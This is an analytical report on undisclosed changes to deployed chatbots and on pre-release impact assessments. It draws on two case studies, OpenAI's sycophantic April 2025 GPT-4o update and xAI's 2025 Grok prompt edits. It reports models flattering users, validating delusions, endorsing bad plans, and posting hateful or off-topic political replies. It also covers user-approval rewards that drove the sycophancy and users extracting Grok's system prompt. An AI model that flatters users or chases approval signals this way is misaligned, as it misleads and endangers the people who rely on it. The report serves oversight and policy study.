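# Should silent changes to deployed AI models require an impact assessment before release?

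## What a silent change is and what an assessment would involve

A silent change is a change to a deployed AI system that materially alters its behaviour towards users and that the company running it does not publicly disclose. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers the companies control, so a company can change its chatbot for all users at once, without a download and often under the same product name.

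In a pre-release impact assessment, a company would examine and document how some of these changes may affect users before releasing them, with a stated rule for when to hold a change back. Whether companies should have to carry one out depends partly on which of a chatbot's many parts they are changing, since some are only a few paragraphs of text.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Examples are further training and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights: standing instructions, safety filters, search, tools, the rules for choosing between models, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer.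 Surface-layer changes affect the point where people use the model. For example, a chatbot and the interface for developers may behave differently, or the company may swap models in the middle of a session. The paper argues that most governance rules apply to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the other two.

Training new weights can take anywhere from hours, for a light adjustment, to months. Once the weights exist, a company can deploy them within days. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began moving paying users to GPT-6 on 7 October 2026 and planned to start on free users the next day.

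Developers who build on a model through its API, the interface by which other software calls it, have some protection against silent changes. They can request a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or an alias, which is a name that the company can point at a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a snapshot dated 23 April 2026 and explains that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. One alias, described in OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed it on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, in nearly identical entries that don't describe what changed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* told developers that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*,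 each model name is itself a snapshot.

People who use the chatbot have less ability to stay on a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, when GPT-6 arrived, the company moved everyone whose menu was set to "Latest" to the new model and left those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol on that model. Choosing a model by name therefore helps, but the name refers to a product line, and the company can change the model offered under it.

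The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Changing it requires only a text edit and no training run, which makes it one of the fastest ways to alter a chatbot. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, and listed the change in its *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude apps. For current models, its *System prompts* page gives one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and the versions for other chats are unpublished. Edits to the apps' prompts do not apply to the API, so a developer who tests Claude there will not see them.

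A chatbot's persona is its tone, character and manner. Both training and the system prompt shape it, so it can change slowly or quickly. Ordinary users notice this layer most. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed. Smaller changes are harder to notice. In March 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Someone who chats a little less as a result, or a little more after the opposite change, has no particular reason to attribute this to an update.

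Default settings are values that apply unless the user picks others. One is reasoning effort, which governs how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI lowered the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026 and again on 3 February. It says it makes such adjustments periodically, based on experiments that balance answer quality against speed. Users will notice that answers come faster, but a single user can hardly judge whether answers to hard questions have become slightly worse.

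Safety classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model replies. A company can retrain one, or move the threshold at which it blocks a reply, without changing the main model. Only the people whose requests are refused notice the change, and OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on biological and cybersecurity requests sometimes affect legitimate ones. A change that makes a classifier more lenient will therefore draw few complaints.

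Routing is the choice of which model answers. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that a new routing system may switch to a different model for a single message when a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Usage limits also cause switches. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not offer the smaller model in the menu.

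Snapshots do not protect against changes to classifiers or routing. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name constant, but it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to act differently.

### One number, worked through

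Sampling logic includes temperature, a setting that shows how much one number can do while the weights stay as they were. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every candidate, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, which usually ranges from 0 to 2 (*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, 2024). At T = 1 the model uses the probabilities it learned. Higher values make them more even, and as T approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top candidate (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026).

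Suppose three words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent when T is 1, and the company lowers T to 0.5. Dividing every score by 0.5 doubles it, which has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so rescaling gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The least likely word used to appear once in ten tries and now appears about once in 46.

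Nobody could detect this from one answer, because all three words remain possible at both settings. By a standard sample-size calculation, a tester tracking how often the top word appeared would need to run the same prompt about a hundred times before the change and a hundred times after it to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the settings apart. Fixing the temperature at 0 removes much of this randomness, but as Abraham and Bucknall point out, it doesn't guarantee that the same snapshot will still be there next month.

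Developers used to choose the temperature themselves, but on some of the newest models the company sets it and could change it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove the parameter from any request in which the model reasons. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the parameter.

### Disclosed, tested, reviewed

An unannounced edit counts as a silent change only if it materially alters the model's behaviour, and "materially" is the difficult word in that definition. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) count a change as material if it is significant enough, in a given context of use, to affect whether people are justified in relying on the system. The same edit might then be trivial for someone asking for recipes and material for a doctor checking a dose. That seems the right test, but it is awkward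 to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker does not know in advance what each user relies on it for.

Disclosure can also be partial. In their scoring, Abraham and Bucknall treat a change as silent unless the company links it to a named version and a date. OpenAI's entries for its ChatGPT alias give a date but don't describe the change, so developers must work out for themselves what is different.

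Whether a company disclosed a change is a separate question from whether it tested the change or whether anyone outside the company reviewed it, though discussions of silent changes often conflate the three. A company can test a new persona for weeks and tell nobody, or announce a new default on the day it ships without having tested it. An outside body could also review a change confidentially, which would leave users uninformed. Abraham and Bucknall's wording blurs the distinction a little by listing re-evaluation, alongside public documentation and version numbers, among the things that stop an update from being silent, since a re-evaluation kept inside the company doesn't tell users why the answers have changed.

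A company that has tested a change may still not have assessed its impact. For example, a company planning to lower a model's default reasoning effort might run an A/B test, in which some users get the new setting and others keep the old one. The test would show whether users prefer faster replies, but it would measure preferences rather than errors and expose users to the change before its effects are known. An assessment in the sense above would begin with a written description of the change and of who might rely on the old behaviour. Staff would decide in advance how large a rise in errors would block the release. They would then run both settings many times on the same questions, including ones where users cannot easily check the reply, and count the errors. They would record the result, the name of the person who made the decision, and how to return everyone to the earlier version. For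 a change of persona, staff would follow much the same procedure but check different things, such as whether the model now agrees with users who are wrong.

### From an internal log to prior approval

The lightest duty a law or voluntary code could impose is an internal log of what the company changed, when and why. Users learn nothing from it, but without it nobody can reconstruct a failure. Ferrario and Hatherley list missing records as one way an update becomes impossible to explain.

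Public notice, the next option, lets users and businesses adjust or run their own checks, but it does not require the company to test anything. A duty to assess goes further because the company must look for harm before release and have a rule for stopping, though it still judges its own product. The EU's AI Act already has something like this for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale and, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe, renew it after a "substantial modification".

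If the company must also file its assessment with a regulator, it writes knowing that an outsider can read and challenge it. Filing need not delay a release, but prior approval does, because the company must wait for the regulator to agree. There are ways to reduce this delay. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning centres on a plan that sets out expected changes and the methods for making them safely.

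The steps are ordered from least to most burdensome for the company. A law could skip some of them, for instance by requiring an assessment but no public notice. It could also attach different duties to different changes, as Abraham and Bucknall propose with a set of triggers.

### The case for and the case against

People who use an AI system learn when to trust it and which of its answers to check, and they base decisions on that knowledge. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that an update can make this knowledge out of date while the user continues to rely on it. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns that silent changes by a model's provider can also invalidate a firm's testing and leave it unable to reproduce or audit past outputs.

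A notice would help such a firm, which has staff to rerun its tests, but it would help an ordinary user much less. This is the best reason to ask for assessment as well as disclosure. Users are badly placed to catch some changes. If a model becomes more flattering, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, many of the people it affects may like it better. Only the company knows a change is coming and has both versions, so it can compare them before release more easily than anyone else can afterwards.

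However, many updates are repairs. Users keep the faulty version while a fix awaits assessment, and a rule that makes every change burdensome will discourage small corrections as well as careless edits. Ferrario and Hatherley want more openness, but they reject halting updates, because systems become outdated as the world changes, and they reject announcing every update, because users would get too many notices to follow. Their argument concerns disclosure, mostly in high-stakes settings such as medicine, but it also applies to impact assessments. Staff who must assess every edit to a system prompt will soon fill in the forms by rote, and the important assessments will be hard to tell from the routine ones.

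Hardly anyone, then, has reason to want a full assessment of every change, so much depends on whether a company can identify which changes need one before it tests them. A one-line edit may look trivial but have significant effects, and discovering them takes some of the testing that sorting the changes was meant to avoid.

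## The April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and some of its staff had sensed that something was wrong, so the case shows that a pre-release assessment can fail.

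### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its own account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that there was no official changelog. OpenAI did mention changes to how GPT-4o saved memories about users, better science and mathematics skills, and a more active effort to steer conversations towards productive results.

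Users could not have known from this to expect more flattery. OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. Although the update was public, the change that mattered most to users was silent. OpenAI had not measured that change, so it could hardly have described it accurately.

Over the weekend, users posted examples. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT said it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that GPT-4o called a user's joke plan to sell excrement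 on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000. It also describes a more worrying test, in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and GPT-4o praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and decided by Sunday 27 April to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said was the prompt's wording before and after the edit. According to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), the earlier version had instructions to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and the later version had instructions to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. A rule requiring an impact assessment before every change would have delayed this patch unless the rule exempted emergencies.

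The patch was only a stopgap. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to control something as nuanced as how a model disagrees. On Monday 28 April the company began returning all users to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had been switched by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day.

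OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it too had been criticized as sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. GG had also improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains by going back further. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

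### How reward signals shape a model

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each one, engineers started with a pre-trained model, which had already learned to predict text, and trained it to imitate good replies written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

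A reward signal is a way of scoring one quality of a reply. OpenAI's signals covered such matters as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. A simple way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + … + w_n r_n(y)

Here r_k(y) is signal k's score for reply y, and w_k is that signal's weight. Raising one weight makes the other signals count for relatively less, even if their weights stay the same.

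The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes such as updates to memory and more recent training data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

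The numbers in this example of how this can happen are invented, because OpenAI's account gives no weights. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan and the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the user-approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. At first the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2. One change shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. Another lets the model use remembered details about the user, which makes the flattering reply seem more helpful and raises its primary score to 0.6.

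| Training set-up | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| More weight on user approval | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| More use of remembered details | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Either change alone leaves the frank reply with the higher score, but the two together make training favour flattery. An engineer who tested each change separately and checked only which reply scored higher would see no problem, although each change cut the frank reply's lead from 0.14 to 0.06.

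OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. It had seen some cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. The evidence about user feedback is stronger. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams investigating HH reached the same conclusion.

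User approval had also shaped GPT-4o long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which republishes a Wall Street Journal report, says that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People who worked on the model told the newspaper that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe. The thumbs signal thus added to an existing pressure, which may explain why the March version was sycophantic too.

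### What OpenAI's checks showed

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before users see it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

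The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the release process.

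OpenAI then A/B tested the surviving candidates on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and usage patterns. HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This result was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured whether users approved. Learning to flatter would help a model do well on such a test but make it a worse adviser. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that a company can train a model to share users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons and then "max out the score".

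Only the expert spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", picked up the problem. In these checks, experienced model designers talk to a new version at length and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Some said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. Their sources said the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

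The two accounts suggest different remedies. OpenAI mainly needed a better test if its testers had only a vague unease, but if they had already named the problem, it also needed a decision process that gave their warning more weight. In both accounts, the company chose to follow good metrics over the testers' judgement, which it has since called the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

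### How far the behaviour shifted

The size of the change is hard to establish. OpenAI called the model "noticeably more sycophantic" but gave no before-and-after score. The screenshots show that the model could produce extreme flattery, but not how often it did, because people posted the most absurd replies and many had set out to provoke them.

Reporters also ran small tests. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense. This is a single reply from the restored version, with no reply from the withdrawn version to compare it to.

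Researchers cannot easily study the April 2025 version now. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot of GPT-4o's later versions, and the last fixed one dates from November 2024. Developers could use an alias to reach the changing ChatGPT version, but OpenAI removed it in February 2026, the same month it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Published benchmarks compare GPT-4o with other models, so they provide little evidence about HH in particular. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measured social sycophancy, which includes validating users' feelings and accepting their framing of a problem, and found that GPT-4o had some of the highest rates among the models tested. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it examined gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65 per cent of the models were less sycophantic than the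 average of GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. The study found no significant trend by release date since 2024. HH was therefore probably an exaggerated version of a common tendency rather than an isolated defect.

It is also hard to say how much harm the April update caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But those conversations took place over many months, and the update was available for less than a week. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and said in a court filing that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*,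 2025).

Other lawsuits concern the original release of GPT-4o as well as its later behaviour. In one, described by the Tech Justice Law Project, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market without meaningful safety testing. A California judge ordered 13 cases against the company to proceed together in early 2026. Even if the plaintiffs prove their allegations, the cases may reveal more about GPT-4o in general than about one update. But they make it harder to regard the rollback as the end of the problem, since it returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that Altman had called too sycophantic.

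### Would a required assessment have stopped it?

A law that only required OpenAI to assess the update would probably have changed nothing. The company could have filed its good evaluation scores, the favourable A/B result and a note that some testers had reservations, and released HH on the same day. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, who used to work on evaluations at OpenAI, argues that the company had not run the right tests, but he also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one.

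Whether an impact assessment would have caught the sycophancy depends on the test used. Much early research measured propositional sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken claim. On one such benchmark, by Fanous and colleagues, GPT-4o had the lowest rate and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the highest. *ELEPHANT* found the reverse for social sycophancy. OpenAI might therefore have run a reputable test of factual agreement, seen the update pass, and released it with more confidence.

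A useful assessment would have had to test for the failures OpenAI described, in which the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Testers would need to simulate users who are about to make a bad decision or who hold a delusion, and check whether the model pushes back. Some of these conversations should be long, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, after Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a test of single replies would miss. Testers would also need to run the finished model with memory switched on, since each change had looked harmless on its own.

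The test must also not penalise appropriate warmth. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, found that *ELEPHANT*'s measure of validation flagged warm replies even when the situation called for warmth. Cold replies scored almost perfectly on that measure, yet 56.5 per cent of the time they failed to give support that fitted the situation. A company required to minimise such a score could end up with a chatbot that is curt with bereaved users. *FIGS* claims that *ELEPHANT*'s score cannot distinguish flattery from appropriate warmth, but does not claim that *ELEPHANT* ranks models wrongly. The remedy is to test with both users who deserve encouragement and users who don't.

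This testing need not be slow. If the old version endorses a bad plan in 10 per cent of test conversations and the new one does so in 20 per cent, a standard sample-size calculation shows that about 200 conversations with each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Companies now run far larger comparisons. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations on each of two recent models and scored their sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. Writing good test cases and checking that the automated judge scores them sensibly take much longer than running the tests.

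The company would also need to choose the baseline for its blocking score. If it compared each version only with the one before, a series of small increases in sycophancy could pass, and HH would have been more likely to pass because GG was already sycophantic. A fixed limit avoids this. But a limit strict enough to protect users might also have ruled out GG, which OpenAI kept for its better mathematics and coding. This suggests the company would have been tempted to set a lenient limit if nobody outside had to approve it.

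The Model Behavior team knew most about the problem but evidently could not stop the release. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his product. It would be natural for someone in that position to trust an A/B test that showed people coming back. A veto would have been more useful if held by the Model Behavior team or by a safety official whose performance was not judged on growth.

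A regulator with power to approve releases would have been independent, but it would have known only what was in the file. Strong scores and a few testers' unease would have given it little basis for a refusal. It could have helped earlier by requiring the file to include a sycophancy test and a limit. To change the outcome, OpenAI would probably have needed both a relevant test and someone with the authority to act on it. If it had only the test, executives could have weighed a bad result against users' enthusiasm. A veto might have been enough without a test if its holder had been willing to block a popular update on professional judgement, as OpenAI now says it should have done.

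A good assessment might still have missed the problem. OpenAI argues that evaluations cannot catch everything and that real-world use reveals subtle faults, and public use did reveal this one within two days. But the small A/B test was also real-world use, and its results favored the update. Users rated replies in private, whereas complaints grew once people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling everyone brilliant. A slower rollout would therefore have helped only if OpenAI had also looked for something other than user approval.

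### OpenAI's promises and what followed

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain each update's known limitations.

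OpenAI has a mixed record of giving notice of model changes. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring then detected more content flags. The notes contain no entry for the snapshot's release, so readers learned of the change only when OpenAI reversed it.

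In September 2025, paying subscribers objected to ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to a different model. One called the switches "silent overrides", and subscribers could not turn them off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI had announced routing for moments of "acute distress" earlier that month, The Decoder reported, but OpenAI's Nick Turley explained its wider scope only after users had complained. OpenAI later said that a note under some replies would show when ChatGPT had used GPT-5.

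OpenAI published notices more regularly in 2026. It posted entries for changes in the tone of its Instant models in January, February, March and May, including the small revision to teaser phrases. In October, its ChatGPT release notes mentioned that some subscribers might see a different model and effort level in a default preset. A year earlier, it had left such subtle changes unexplained.

OpenAI was still slow to disclose a change to reasoning effort. It reduced thinking time on 10 January 2026, but the entry recording this is dated 4 February. The entry also discloses that the January change had accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which users choose when they want more careful answers, and that OpenAI had only just restored it. Users of that setting therefore got less thinking time than before for more than three weeks. OpenAI has also explained known limitations inconsistently.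 A voice update in June 2025 came with a clear list of faults, but the 2026 entries on the tone of the Instant models have no such list. The undescribed changes to the ChatGPT alias also fall short of the promise.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to block launches over behaviour, because release notes don't record what a company holds back. There are some signs of change. OpenAI said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and it described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable". A year later Altman told TIME that safety mattered more than momentum and that the company was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, though he was speaking about safety in general.

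The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low republished. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

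That balance may well be better than it was in April 2025, but outsiders can hardly check this from the update notices. When OpenAI changed the tone of its Instant models in 2026, the notices described the intended improvement but gave no sycophancy score for either version.

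## The 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt

OpenAI knew it was releasing a new version of GPT-4o, even if it misjudged the effects. Elon Musk's company xAI had less control over its chatbot, Grok. Three times in 2025, a few lines of text in Grok's instructions changed what it told the public, and each time xAI said afterwards that it had not approved or had not intended the change. Grok answers people privately in an app and publicly on X, where anyone can prompt a reply by typing "@grok" in a post. xAI now operates as SpaceXAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

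### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users on X noticed an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions behind its answer. Grok called Musk "a notable contender" and revealed the instruction about Musk and Trump.

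Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and Euronews confirmed that it was gone. Nolan describes the censorship as brief but gives no start time.

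This edit did less damage than the later ones, since Grok still named Musk. But as with those edits, one person changed a public chatbot's answers and, by xAI's account, nobody else at the company reviewed the change first. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. That access did expose the line, but only after it had gone live and someone asked.

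### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X to make it give what xAI later called "a specific response on a political topic". Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Some replies said that Grok's creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

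Anyone could notice this, because the replies were public and obviously off topic. They stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee it did not name. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that many people were sceptical, since xAI had given a similar explanation in February and its owner is a politically active South African. Without a published log of edits, outsiders have only xAI's word for who did it. xAI also did not make clear whether the same edit had led Grok to question the Holocaust death toll at around the same time, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

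xAI did make one useful admission. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," it wrote, in a statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Code review normally means that a second engineer approves a change before it goes live. xAI had such a rule, but its software evidently did not enforce it. The company promised extra checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and it published its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

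### July: retired instructions return

Two changes to Grok came close together in July 2025, and their effects are easy to confuse. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI deliberately told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Both lines appeared in the published prompt, so this was not a silent change.

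On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison guessed at first that the new lines were the cause. The Grok account then posted a different explanation in a post-mortem, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces. According to the post-mortem, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July xAI updated some of the code that feeds the bot. The update unexpectedly added eleven retired instructions, but the underlying model stayed the same.

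xAI staff ran experiments, including ablations that removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. They blamed three lines: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Musk had said on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

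xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the old instructions and simulated the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem had gone. It also added monitoring and pre-release checks, which it did not describe.

This explanation is plausible, but the post-mortem gives no figures from the experiments, and the deliberate "politically incorrect" line may have contributed. After the posts, xAI removed that line from Grok 3's prompt, but Grok 4's prompt still contained a version of it, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that any prompt could be the whole cause, because a small edit does not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, companies should test each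 new model with bad prompts before release, which would offer some protection even against an edit that nobody reviews.

The deliberate edits also changed Grok's political answers. The New York Times asked Grok a set of questions under successive prompts. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. xAI could have run a similar test in an afternoon before releasing the edits.

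### Is the published prompt the one in use?

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI's repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, along with text that xAI inserts before API requests. The institute found no similar disclosure at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Publishing prompts can make changes to them easy to follow. In mid-July, for example, xAI disclosed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and anyone could read the line xAI added to stop this.

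However, Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the instructions xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts do not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated the prompt repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even this might not have helped in July, since a script that copied the main prompt file would have missed lines that other code added.

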